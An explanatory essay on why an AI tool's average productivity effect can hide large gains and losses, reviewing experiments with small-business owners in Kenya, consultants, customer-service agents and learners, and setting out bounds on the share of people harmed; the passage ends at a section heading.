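# Why the average productivity effect of a general-purpose tool can hide large gains and losses

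## The claim that a near-zero average can hide large effects

A general-purpose tool, such as a computer or an AI assistant, is one that people can apply to many different kinds of work. Economists and employers tend to summarize its effect on productivity (output per unit of input, usually per hour worked) with a single number, the average difference the tool makes across all the people or tasks they studied. That average can be close to zero even when the tool has large effects, because it may save a lot of time in some uses and waste a lot in others. Anyone who can tell those uses apart could gain a good deal by using the tool only where it helps.

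Nobody disputes the arithmetic behind this argument, but people disagree about whether it describes any real tool, because a small average could also mean that the tool is useless everywhere, that it is excellent at something that takes up little of anyone's week, or that its gains have not yet appeared.

The puzzle is older than AI. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, his 1987 review of a book on American manufacturing, the economist Robert Solow wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox, and Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) argued in *Return of the Solow Paradox?* that others had declared it solved too soon. Economists class computers as a general-purpose technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) list three features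 of such a technology (wide diffusion, related innovations that follow from it, and continued improvement of the core technology) and judge that AI has all three.

### Average, subgroup and individual effects

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines labour productivity as the ratio of real output to hours worked. It also publishes total factor productivity, which compares output with the combined measured inputs of labour and capital, plus energy, materials and services in its industry figures. The two measures can differ when a tool costs money. If a firm buys an AI subscription and its staff then finish the same work in fewer hours, output per hour rises whatever the subscription costs, but total factor productivity rises only if the saved hours are worth more than the subscription. The rest of the argument here uses hours because time is simpler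 to start with.

The average effect of a tool is the mean difference it makes across all the people or tasks in a study. Researchers call this the average treatment effect in an experiment that assigns the tool at random. A subgroup effect is the average effect within one kind of user or task, such as new employees or drafting. Both average the effects on individual people doing individual pieces of work. Nobody can observe those individual effects directly, because a person does a given piece of work either with the tool or without it.

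Subramanian, Kim and Christakis (2018), in *The "average" treatment effect*, think the real reason researchers report averages is that they can estimate them, whether or not the average is what anyone needs to know. They ask the reader to imagine two successful trials. In one, 90% of the people treated benefit. In the other, only 10% do, and the remaining 90% either notice nothing or get worse. Someone who looked only at whether each treatment worked on average would call both a success.

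A large average gain can mislead as easily as a small one. Acemoglu and colleagues studied American manufacturing between 1980 and 2009. They found that industries whose share of investment going to computers was one standard deviation higher gained about 10% per decade in output per worker relative to other industries. Almost all of this gain came from the industries that make computers, so it doesn't show a broad payoff from using computers. When the economists excluded the computer makers, the heavy investors had no net advantage by 2009.

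Breaking an average into subgroups helps only if the subgroups separate those who gain from those who lose. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, studied a welfare reform in Connecticut that, according to standard theory, should have led some women to work more and others to work less. An average could hide both responses. Splitting the women into the usual subgroups did not solve this problem, because the effects varied far more within subgroups than the averages varied between them. The same could happen with a category like "drafting", which might cover routine letters that an AI assistant finishes in a minute and delicate ones that it makes slower to write.

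### One 40-hour week

Suppose a worker has a fixed amount of work to get through, and the tool changes how long each part of it takes. Then the total change in hours is

$$\Delta H = \sum_i h_i \, p_i$$

where $h_i$ is the number of hours the worker spends on use $i$ without the tool, and $p_i$ is the proportional change in time when the tool comes in (−0.5 if the time halves, +0.2 if it grows by a fifth). Each use counts in proportion to the time it takes up.

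Now take someone who works 40 hours and uses an AI assistant for everything it could plausibly help with.

| Kind of work | Hours without the tool | Change in time | Hours saved (−) or lost (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 8 | −50% | −4 |
| Fact-finding | 4 | −25% | −1 |
| Unfamiliar judgement problems | 8 | +50% | +4 |
| Upkeep of familiar material | 5 | +20% | +1 |
| Work that does not involve the tool | 15 | 0 | 0 |
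| Total | 40 | | 0 |

The worker saves five hours on drafting and fact-finding but loses five on other tasks, so the week still takes 40 hours. An employer who measured only total hours would report that the assistant had no effect. If the worker had used it only for drafting and fact-finding, the same work would have taken 35 hours, which is about 14% more output per hour.

The percentages are invented but not far-fetched. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the experiments by the economist Alex Imas (2026), includes programmers who finished a small self-contained task 55.8% faster with AI, consultants who worked 25.1% faster on tasks within the AI's competence, and experienced developers who took 19% longer on code they already knew well. Of the four rows, the one for judgement problems fits the evidence least closely. On a task outside the AI's competence,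 the consultants with AI did worse by 19 percentage points, but this measures quality rather than time, so the extra four hours in the table stand in for the time needed to find and fix wrong answers. The experiments date from 2023 and 2025, and the tools have improved enormously since, so the results make the pattern plausible but don't establish which row a current model belongs in.

The formula works only with changes in time, because percentage changes in speed don't average in the same way. Halving the time for a task doubles output per hour, a gain of 100%, while taking 50% longer cuts output per hour by only a third. Converting each of the four uses in the table to a change in output per hour, then averaging them by the hours originally spent, would give a productivity gain of about 23%, even though the week's work took no less time.

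### The average belongs to a mix of uses

Even if every percentage in the table stays the same, the total changes with how the worker spends the week. If drafting takes up 16 hours of the original 40-hour week instead of 8, and work that does not involve the tool takes up only 7, the tool saves eight hours on drafting instead of four. The other rows stay the same, so the week falls to 36 hours. The worker saves time because more of the week goes to work the tool is good at. With 4 hours of drafting and 12 of judgement problems, the original 40-hour week grows to 44.

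So three evaluators could study the same assistant in three offices and correctly report that it saves a tenth of the working week, that it has no effect, and that it wastes a tenth. A claim like "this tool raises productivity by so many per cent" is incomplete unless it specifies whose work was measured and in what proportions.

The same caution applies equally to optimistic and pessimistic averages. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, pooled the early studies and found an average gain of 17%, with large differences between studies. This is evidence against assuming that AI's average effect at work must be near zero, but only for the tasks researchers chose to study. *Some Evidence on AI Productivity and Labor Markets* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, points out that studies of AI tend to look at jobs where large gains seemed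 likely, so their results shouldn't be applied to the whole economy. In terms of the formula, the studies provide some of the $p_i$ but very little information about the $h_i$.

The average effect is the number a firm needs if it must give the tool to everybody or to nobody, and its staff will use it much as the people in the study did. The average misleads when someone can be more selective about who uses the tool or for what, or has a different mix of work. After reviewing trials in software and medicine, Lobentanzer (2026) concludes in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* that headline averages will systematically misrepresent the benefit to any particular user or team, which seems too strong as a general rule.

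### No effect, cancellation and dilution

A careful study could find a small average effect for three reasons. The tool may make no real difference to any use, so every $p_i$ is close to zero. There may be cancellation, where gains in some uses offset losses in others, as in the 40-hour week above. Or there may be dilution, where the tool has a real benefit but only for a small share of the work. For example, an assistant that doubles a worker's speed on a task that takes 2 hours out of 40 saves one hour, or only 2.5% of the week.

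These readings call for different decisions. If the tool has no effect anywhere, the worker should save the subscription fee and the time it takes to learn it. No better way of using it exists, and an employer can ban it without losing any productivity.

Under dilution, the worker should use the tool wherever it applies but expect only a small overall gain. For most salaried work, saving one hour a week would easily justify the tool's price. Even if the tool did the two-hour task instantly, it would save only 5% of the worker's time, so finding more tasks for the tool would help more than improving it.

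When gains and losses cancel, the average is almost useless for deciding how to use the tool. In the example, a manager who forbids the assistant and a manager who insists on it for everything both end up with a 40-hour week. Saving the five hours requires knowing which tasks the assistant helps with. A worker who wrongly uses it for half of the judgement problems loses two of those hours. People are not always good judges of this: the developers in Imas's list who took 19% longer with AI believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. For a tool with offsetting effects, the possible gain from selective use is therefore an upper limit, and how much of it people achieve depends on how easily they can recognise the bad uses.

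Dilution shrinks an effect but can't reduce it to zero or change its sign, while cancellation can produce any total, including a loss. In practice, this difference is only of limited help in telling the two apart, because a study with ordinary statistical noise can't distinguish a 1% gain from no effect.

There is some evidence for all three readings, and evidence for dilution is the easiest to find. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used a November 2024 survey to estimate how much time generative AI had saved people in the previous week. MacroBusiness' *Is AI a productivity disaster?* (2025) quotes the bank's finding that people who used AI saved 5.4% of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%. These figures imply that AI users accounted for only about a quarter of all hours worked. Workers estimated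 their own savings, so the 5.4% may be inaccurate, but the drop to 1.4% comes entirely from dilution, which would shrink any starting figure. Adoption has grown since then, though Carollo and colleagues (2026) still find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Low use can also dilute the average effect within an experiment. Lobentanzer describes a randomised trial at UCLA of two software products that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. One product cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% on average, but they used the software in only about a third of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, and if they were otherwise like the rest, the product cut note-writing time in them by roughly 30%. The other product had no statistically significant effect at similar levels of use, so low use cannot fully explain the results for this kind of software.

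At the scale of a country, dilution can be so severe that the total carries almost no information about a tool's effect. Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, calculated the effect for computers. The stock of information technology in the United States was then worth about 10% of a year's national output. A 20% return on that stock would have raised output by 2%, or about 0.06 percentage points a year over the roughly 30 years it took to build up. Any return between −20% and +40% would have moved annual growth by no more than about 0.1 points, so the national growth rate would have looked much the same whether computers were a terrible investment or a superb one. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, puts the small share of computers in the economy first in a list of common explanations for Solow's remark.

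Brynjolfsson's review contains an early hint that gains and losses can cancel out. Cron and Sobol looked at 138 medical supply wholesalers in 1983 and found no significant effect of computers on average, but the firms that had invested heavily in computers tended to perform either very well or very badly. One resulting hypothesis was that computers reinforce existing management, so that well-organised firms get better and muddled firms get more muddled. The pattern is only suggestive, because the wholesalers chose how much to spend, and Brynjolfsson himself takes the split as a sign that the analysis left out an important variable. A randomised experiment provides much stronger evidence, and *Who Uses AI (and How)?* by Imas points to one among small businesses in Kenya, where an AI adviser had no effect on average while stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost.

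Real tools will often show a mixture of dilution and cancellation. Another study in Brynjolfsson's review, by Weill, separated manufacturers' computer spending by purpose and found clear productivity gains from routine data processing but no detectable gains from sales-support systems or e-mail. Averaging these uses together dilutes the gain from data processing. If some of the sales systems had also wasted people's time, those losses would have cancelled part of the gain, and a researcher with only the firm-wide total could not have distinguished the two effects.

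### Two senses of a harmful use

So far, a harmful use has meant one that makes the user less productive, as when a worker takes longer over a judgement problem with the assistant than without it. Brynjolfsson discusses this kind of harm as mismanagement, and one of his examples is an outdated habit. In 1960 it was sensible to gather all the readily available information before making a decision. Once computers made vastly more information available, following the same rule could overwhelm the decision-maker.

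A use can also be harmful because it benefits the user at other people's expense, which Brynjolfsson calls redistribution. His examples include advance knowledge of the weather or of demand, which can be very profitable to the trader who gets it first even though it doesn't increase production. Marketing can work the same way when a firm's new customers come from its rivals. In these cases, firms that buy the technology gain, and firms that don't buy it lose ground to them. The average effect on the firms that use the technology may be large and positive while the effect on the whole industry is zero.

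Suppose an office employee saves an hour by using an AI assistant to write a report, but the report is longer than it needed to be, and six colleagues each spend an extra ten minutes reading it. The office as a whole has saved no time. A study that tracks only the people using the tool would count the hour saved and miss the hour lost, so it needs to include everyone whose time the tool affects.

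The remedies also differ. If a tool slows down someone's own work, they have every reason to stop using it and only need to find out that it does. But a person who gains at a colleague's expense may keep using it even when they understand the effect, so the employer, or whoever else is harmed, has to change the rules.

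## Experiments in which one AI tool helped some work and harmed other work

The strongest evidence that gains and losses from a real AI tool can cancel out comes from the experiment among small businesses in Kenya. Its researchers published two accounts with slightly different numbers. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, contains the final headline figures. The earlier working paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), contains the detailed statistics.

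### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

In 2023 the team recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements. The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and computer shops. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

The researchers gave about half of the owners, chosen at random, free use of an AI assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. It was built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and its instructions described Kenyan small businesses, so an owner who asked how to raise money would hear about a *chama* (an informal savings group) rather than venture capital. Each answer offered three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one. The other owners received business-training guides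 from the International Labour Organization. Such guides rarely change anything, and only one owner in the study mentioned theirs when describing changes to the business. The guides mainly ensured that both groups received some help, so that any difference between them would come from the AI and not from the attention.

Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times about their weekly and monthly revenue and profit. They combined the answers into one index, measured in standard deviations (a typical distance from the average). They had registered in advance a plan to compare owners who started above the median on this index with those who started below it.

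The table gives the working paper's estimates. Each p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that large if the assistant had no effect.

| Owners | Effect on the index (standard deviations) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | 0.36 |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.007 |
| Above the median at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 0.07 |
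| Half with the lowest predicted benefit | −0.269 | −0.427 to −0.116 | below 0.0001 |
| Half with the highest predicted benefit | +0.347 | +0.144 to +0.555 | below 0.0001 |

In the published version, the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse, and the stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%". The weaker businesses' loss was about 8% in the working paper. The gap between the two groups shrank slightly, from 0.27 standard deviations in the working paper to over 0.20 in the journal abstract.

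The effects for the weaker and stronger halves average +0.05, the same as the overall effect. The gains slightly outweighed the losses, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It also depends on how a few very high incomes are treated. The average effect is +0.05 when incomes are capped at the 99th percentile and −0.01 when they are capped at the 95th.

Lack of use can't explain the small average effect. Of the 322 owners with access to the assistant, 275 used it at least once, and it left the weaker businesses worse off.

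The evidence that the assistant harmed weaker businesses is better than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. The estimate for the stronger businesses is noisy because a few of them earn far more than the rest, and its p-value of 0.07 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Someone who applies that threshold strictly could accept the harm and remain undecided about whether the assistant helped any business.

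The last two rows of the table weaken that position. For these rows, the researchers used machine learning to rank businesses by predicted benefit, then measured the effect separately in each half of the ranking. Both effects are large and have opposite signs. The share of strong businesses was 33.8 percentage points higher in the half predicted to benefit more.

Two smaller doubts remain. The first is that the team planned to look for differences by gender, earlier use of ChatGPT and starting performance, and found one only for starting performance. The p-value for the gap between weaker and stronger businesses is 0.013. Multiplying it by three, a standard but fairly strict correction for running three tests, gives about 0.04. The same correction raises the p-value for the team's most conservative estimate of the gap from 0.033 to about 0.10. The second doubt is that the results weaken under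 one transformation of the index, though Otis and colleagues argue that it is inappropriate for this kind of data. Overall, the experiment is good evidence of opposite effects, but a second one of the same kind would be very useful.

### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues found no sign that stronger business owners asked the assistant better questions. Weaker and stronger owners were about equally likely to try it (88% and 84%), and sent it similar numbers of messages (18.6 and 15.5 on average) about similar subjects. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49.2% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. A classifier trained on the assistant's answers did no better.

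The difference seems to lie in what the owners did with the advice. They received almost 24 suggestions on average, many more than anyone could carry out in two months, so they had to choose. When surveyed about changes to their businesses, 39% of the weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher among weaker owners with it. A price cut loses money unless it attracts enough extra customers, and advertising costs money immediately, so such generic advice could easily lower profits.

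The stronger owners made more specific changes. One found other sources of power for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé. Their descriptions contained 20% more unusual words ("detergent", "headphones", "rabbit") than those of strong owners without the assistant. They were also 10.8 percentage points more likely to mention the AI, although the surveys hadn't asked about it.

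This explanation is plausible, but the team had not planned the text analysis in advance and calls it exploratory. The interval around the 11.8-point increase runs from just under 1 point to nearly 23. The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain, with an interval from 42% to 58%, so the two groups' messages could differ modestly without the test detecting it. The analysis also does not show that the owners who cut their prices were the ones who lost money.

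Otis and colleagues also say they don't know why some owners kept using an assistant that was costing them money. Part of the reason may be that the owners couldn't tell. A one-year-old food stall's takings vary anyway, and an owner who earns 10% less than they otherwise would have has nothing to compare the month with. The researchers needed a control group of more than 300 businesses to detect the loss.

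David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise of their own to make good use of AI advice, and that human coaches may be able to supply what they lack. The assistant cost a few dollars per person, while conventional business training usually costs hundreds, so a programme could add a fair amount of coaching and still be cheap.

### Consultants on either side of the frontier

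A tool can have opposite effects on different tasks, as well as on different people as in Kenya, even when the tasks look equally hard and the people doing them are equally able. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The paper came out in a journal in March 2026, but the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results describe a model that is now obsolete.

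The "frontier" in the title is the boundary between what an AI can and can't do well. It is jagged because it doesn't follow human intuitions about difficulty. The researchers designed one assignment to fall inside the frontier and one outside it. In the first, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and worked through 18 steps towards its launch, from brainstorming to a press release. In the second, 373 other consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the notes included details that changed the answer.

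Within each assignment, the researchers randomly gave some consultants no AI, some GPT-4, and some both GPT-4 and brief training in how to prompt it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe launch: minutes to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand choice: share with the right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand choice: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
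| Brand choice: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The AI helped consultants with the shoe launch on every measure. Consultants who used it for the brand choice were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, yet they finished sooner and argued their case better. Graders who didn't know the right answer gave higher marks to the recommendations written with AI, including the wrong ones. A manager who looked only at speed and polish would have concluded that the AI helped with both assignments.

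Averaged over the two AI groups, the consultants saved about 9 minutes each on the brand choice, but an extra 19 in every hundred got it wrong. That is roughly 48 minutes saved for each additional wrong answer. If finding and correcting a wrong recommendation takes longer than that, the AI made this assignment slower overall, and a client who spends money on the wrong brand will lose far more than the saved time was worth. Most of the damage came from not knowing which answers were wrong. The whole assignment took only 38 minutes without AI, so consultants who knew could have redone the additional wrong answers by hand and still saved time.

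Consultants trained in prompting did slightly better work on the shoe launch than those given GPT-4 without training, but their accuracy on the brand choice fell by about another 10 percentage points. This further drop is only marginally significant (p = 0.08). If it's real, such training can make people use the tool more without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

The loss was measured on a single task, which the researchers had adjusted over several rounds of pretesting until the AI did poorly on it. The experiment showed that such tasks exist in ordinary consulting work, but not how common they are. Because no consultant did both assignments, it also can't show whether anyone's gains and losses would have balanced over a working week.

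On the shoe launch, the less skilled consultants gained most, which is the reverse of the Kenyan pattern. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants who had scored in the lower half on a preliminary task improved by 31%, while those in the upper half improved by 11%.

### Experienced and inexperienced workers

The best-known study of AI and experience also tested a first-generation tool. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. According to Imas, the agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced ones resolved 30% to 35% more. The most skilled agents gained very little, and the quality of their work sometimes declined slightly.

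This probably happened because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents to everyone else. A new agent learns something from a good reply to copy, while a veteran who already writes such replies just has more to read. The study is good evidence of unequal gains, but much weaker evidence that gains and losses can cancel out, because the losses among the top agents were small and the average effect was clearly positive.

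Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a larger split at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. In early 2024 the company randomly gave an assistant built on its own Qwen models to about half of 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a possible solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. On average, access shortened chats by 1.1% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. But ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest.

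These two numbers may be too large. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so an agent's average for one month depends partly on luck. Some agents in the bottom fifth had just had a bad month, and their ratings would have recovered without AI. Comparing them with similar agents who didn't have the assistant should subtract that recovery, making the estimated effect smaller than the raw improvement. But the raw improvement among the bottom agents with the assistant was 0.80 points, almost the same as the estimated effect, so the comparison subtracted almost nothing. The reverse may have happened at the top, where some agents had just had a lucky month.

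Some evidence of a loss among the top agents doesn't depend on ratings. Their customers became 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within three days. The researchers hadn't sorted agents by how often customers came back, so luck is a less likely explanation. Still, one significant result among many comparisons is modest evidence.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how the top agents juggled several chats at once. When these agents used it, they spent about 27% longer away in other chats, though this estimate is only weakly significant, and took 9% longer to reply. The AI's diagnosis matched the agent's final record about as often for the top agents as for the bottom ones, so its suggestions don't seem to have been the problem.

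The weaker users lost in Kenya, while any losses at Alibaba fell on the stronger ones. Other studies also differ on who benefits. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention an experiment with law examinations in which AI greatly helped the weakest students and lowered the marks of the best. But Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers.

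In *AI and jobs*, a review of the literature, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) find that novices tend to gain more than experienced workers on simple tasks, where the goal is clear and the work needs little outside knowledge or context. On complex tasks, the evidence is mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, which may be why AI has a reputation for helping beginners most.

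Otis and colleagues offer an explanation that fits most of these results. In a narrow task, such as replying to a customer about a refund, nearly every suggestion the AI makes is usable. Beginners gain more than experienced workers because the AI supplies skill they lack. In an open-ended job, such as running a business, the AI produces both good and bad ideas, and to choose well between them the user needs the same knowledge that made some owners successful to begin with.

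If that is right, workers' experience is a poor guide to who should have a tool unless one also knows what work they will use it for. A company that gives its junior support staff an AI assistant because of the Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond result may well be making a good decision, but it would be unwise to conclude from the same result that its junior managers should take strategic advice from a chatbot.

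### Delegating and learning

People of similar ability can also get different results because of how they use the tool. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to spend three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use anything except a language model. On the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

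The students who gained most from ChatGPT were predicted by a skill that Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence: asking clear questions, checking the answers and refining them. Grades and previous knowledge didn't predict who gained most. Beginners with this skill gained a lot, while those without it gained much less. Giving beginners who used ChatGPT a simple list of topics in a sensible order raised their average score from 38% to 45% and narrowed the spread between students, although the improvement was only weakly significant with so few students. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

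The paper's summary reports "limited or even negative" returns for students with little of this skill, but the paper's results don't include a separate estimate for those students. The experiment therefore shows unequal gains but doesn't prove harm. The paper is also unclear about how the skill was measured. It lists the skill among the things students assessed for themselves, but elsewhere says the researchers inferred it from behaviour instead. Also, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 in the group with it, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

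Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a clearer loss in an experiment that Imas summarises. They asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a quiz about the library afterwards, they averaged 50%, against 67% for the engineers without AI (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill engineers most need when checking AI-written code.

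Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which people worked with the assistant. Engineers who handed over the whole task, or who kept asking the AI to fix errors for them, tended to score below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it tended to score 65% or more, about as well as the engineers who worked without AI. This suggests that how engineers use AI matters more than whether they use it, but the engineers chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning. The experiment also had only 52 participants, including those who worked without AI, so each of the six patterns describes only a handful of people.

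An engineer who needs the library for only one afternoon loses nothing by delegating, but for one who will maintain the code for two years, a lower quiz score probably means slower work later. A study that timed only the first task would miss that slowdown.

Cruces and colleagues found no such penalty. In autumn 2025 they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4.1, and then asked them questions about the problem with the assistant switched off. People who had used the AI did no worse on these questions than people who hadn't, and those with less education did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). This is a weaker test of learning than Shen and Tamkin's quiz because the questions came immediately afterwards and covered only that problem.

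People who relied heavily on the AI produced good answers whether or not they engaged with the problem themselves. But only those who combined heavy use with sustained effort did substantially better once they no longer had the AI.

Yao (2026) raises the same concern in a newer observational study, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, which followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. Codeforces doesn't stop users from getting help from AI, while the major international contests forbid it and supervise entrants in person. A programmer who used AI to learn faster and one who used it to avoid practising can submit equally good work on the website. Yao's results are consistent with the supervised contests admitting the first kind of programmer and excluding the second. Because the programmers chose how to use AI, the study can't establish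 how much skill the second kind lost.

### Losses that better models remove

The newest AI model named in these experiments is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Much stronger models have come out since. None of the experiments repeats an older one with a newer model, so any account of which losses have disappeared must rely partly on inference.

Losses caused by the model's own mistakes are the easiest to remove. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect the frontier to move, and note that a new model may bring any given task inside it. Their brand assignment is probably inside it by now, since it only required reading a spreadsheet alongside a few pages of interview notes.

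The consultants' results also suggest how accurate a model must be to avoid doing harm on average when people don't check its answers. Without AI, 15.5% of the consultants got the answer wrong. If a model is wrong less often than that, consultants who copy its answers without reading them will do better on average than consultants working alone, though checking would still help.

The Argentine experiment gives this some support. Its task resembled the brand assignment. Participants had to combine several sources of information, identify a business's problem and write to their boss with a solution. With GPT-4.1, people with less education improved by 1.24 standard deviations and people with more education by 0.83. AI closed about three quarters of the gap between the two groups, and neither did worse with it. However, Cruces and colleagues hadn't designed their task so that the model would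 fail, as the researchers who studied the consultants had, so the better result may be due as much to the task as to the newer AI.

The Kenyan losses are harder to classify. The assistant had only the information the owner typed, and it replied with a list of options. A current model could ask more questions, look at the accounts and recommend one course of action instead of five, which might spare struggling owners a choice they seem to have made badly. But it still wouldn't have the news that the stall next door had just cut its prices unless somebody entered it, and deciding what to enter takes some understanding of the business. Holtz is optimistic, and describes the experiment as "just a few tweaks away" from something that would help the great majority of owners.

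Users' judgement still matters in work that current models do well. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had let them do that they couldn't do before. In 36.9% of the accounts, developers described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, and that developers have to provide the missing judgement. This is risky because people working beyond their own competence are the least able to spot errors there. However, the survey relies on developers' own descriptions and doesn't measure how often such errors happen.

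If Ni and colleagues are right that the assistant harmed Alibaba's top agents by drawing them into other chats, more accurate suggestions would do little for those agents. The company could instead change how many conversations an agent handles at once, or let its best agents switch the assistant off.

Better models could increase the loss of learning, because people have less reason to work through a task themselves when an AI completes it more reliably. The engineers who scored below 40% on Shen and Tamkin's quiz had handed over their work to a tool that barely saved them time, and a tool that saved them a whole day would be much more tempting. Whether they would regret handing over the work depends on how often they later have to work without the tool or check its work.

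## How to tell offsetting effects from no effect

The researchers in Kenya found a gain and a loss behind their small average effect because they had planned in advance to compare stronger businesses with weaker ones. Nobody could have distinguished their assistant from one that did nothing by looking at the average alone. Recruiting more businesses would not have helped, because an ordinary randomised trial never collects the missing information.

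### One outcome per person

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task, and a random half of them have an AI assistant. In each half, 250 people succeed. Because the split was random, the group with the assistant would have had about 250 successes without it, so the average effect is about zero.

But the trial can't show whether a particular person who failed with the assistant would have succeeded without it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), a statistics paper, explains that a trial shows how outcomes are distributed in each group, but not how to pair each person's outcome with the assistant to the outcome they would have had without it.

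Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website test in which half of users click, whichever version of a page they see. The new version may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have gained a click from every user who would have ignored the old version and lost one from every user who would have clicked on it.

### Bounds on the share harmed

The results of a trial put a limit on how many people the tool can have harmed. If each person either succeeds or fails at the task, people fall into four groups, and the letters in this table stand for each group's share of the total.

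| | Succeeds with the tool | Fails with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the tool | $a$ (no difference) | $h$ (harmed) |
| Fails without the tool | $g$ (helped) | $n$ (no difference) |

Let $p_0$ be the success rate without the tool and $p_1$ the success rate with it. Then

$$a + h = p_0, \qquad a + g = p_1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = p_0 - p_1 + g$$

The trial measures $p_0$ and $p_1$ but not $g$. Since $g$ can't be negative, the share harmed is at least $p_0 - p_1$, and it can't be below zero either. For the upper limit, everyone the tool harms would succeed without it, so $h$ is at most $p_0$. They also all fail with it, so $h$ is at most $1 - p_1$. Together,

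$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

If half of the people succeed in both groups, the tool may have harmed anywhere from 0 to 50% of them.

The range is narrower when the average effect is large. Of the consultants who had to choose a brand, 84.5% were right without AI and 70.6% were right with GPT-4. Ignoring sampling error, GPT-4 turned a right answer into a wrong one for between 13.9% and 29.4% of consultants. If the share was 29.4%, GPT-4 also corrected the answer of every consultant who would have been wrong without it.

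Such extremes are hard to believe. In the half-and-half example, a harm rate of 50% would mean that everyone who could do the task alone failed with the tool, while everyone who couldn't do it alone succeeded. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, show that if success with and without the treatment are not negatively correlated, the upper limit on the harm rate falls to $p_0(1 - p_1)$. This is 25% in the half-and-half example and about 25% for the consultants. The assumption is usually reasonable, since people who are good at a task tend to stay good at it when they use the tool. But a trial can't check it, and a tool that helps beginners while distracting experts could violate it.

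Wu and colleagues also explain why the share of people harmed matters even when the average is known. They imagine a drug that saves 80% of one group of patients and kills the other 20%, and that saves 60% of a second group and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is 60 points in both groups. The objection to giving the first group the drug is mainly ethical, but with a productivity tool there is also a chance to raise that group's average gain from 60 points to 80, if the people it harms can recognise themselves and stop using it.

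### How subgroups narrow the range

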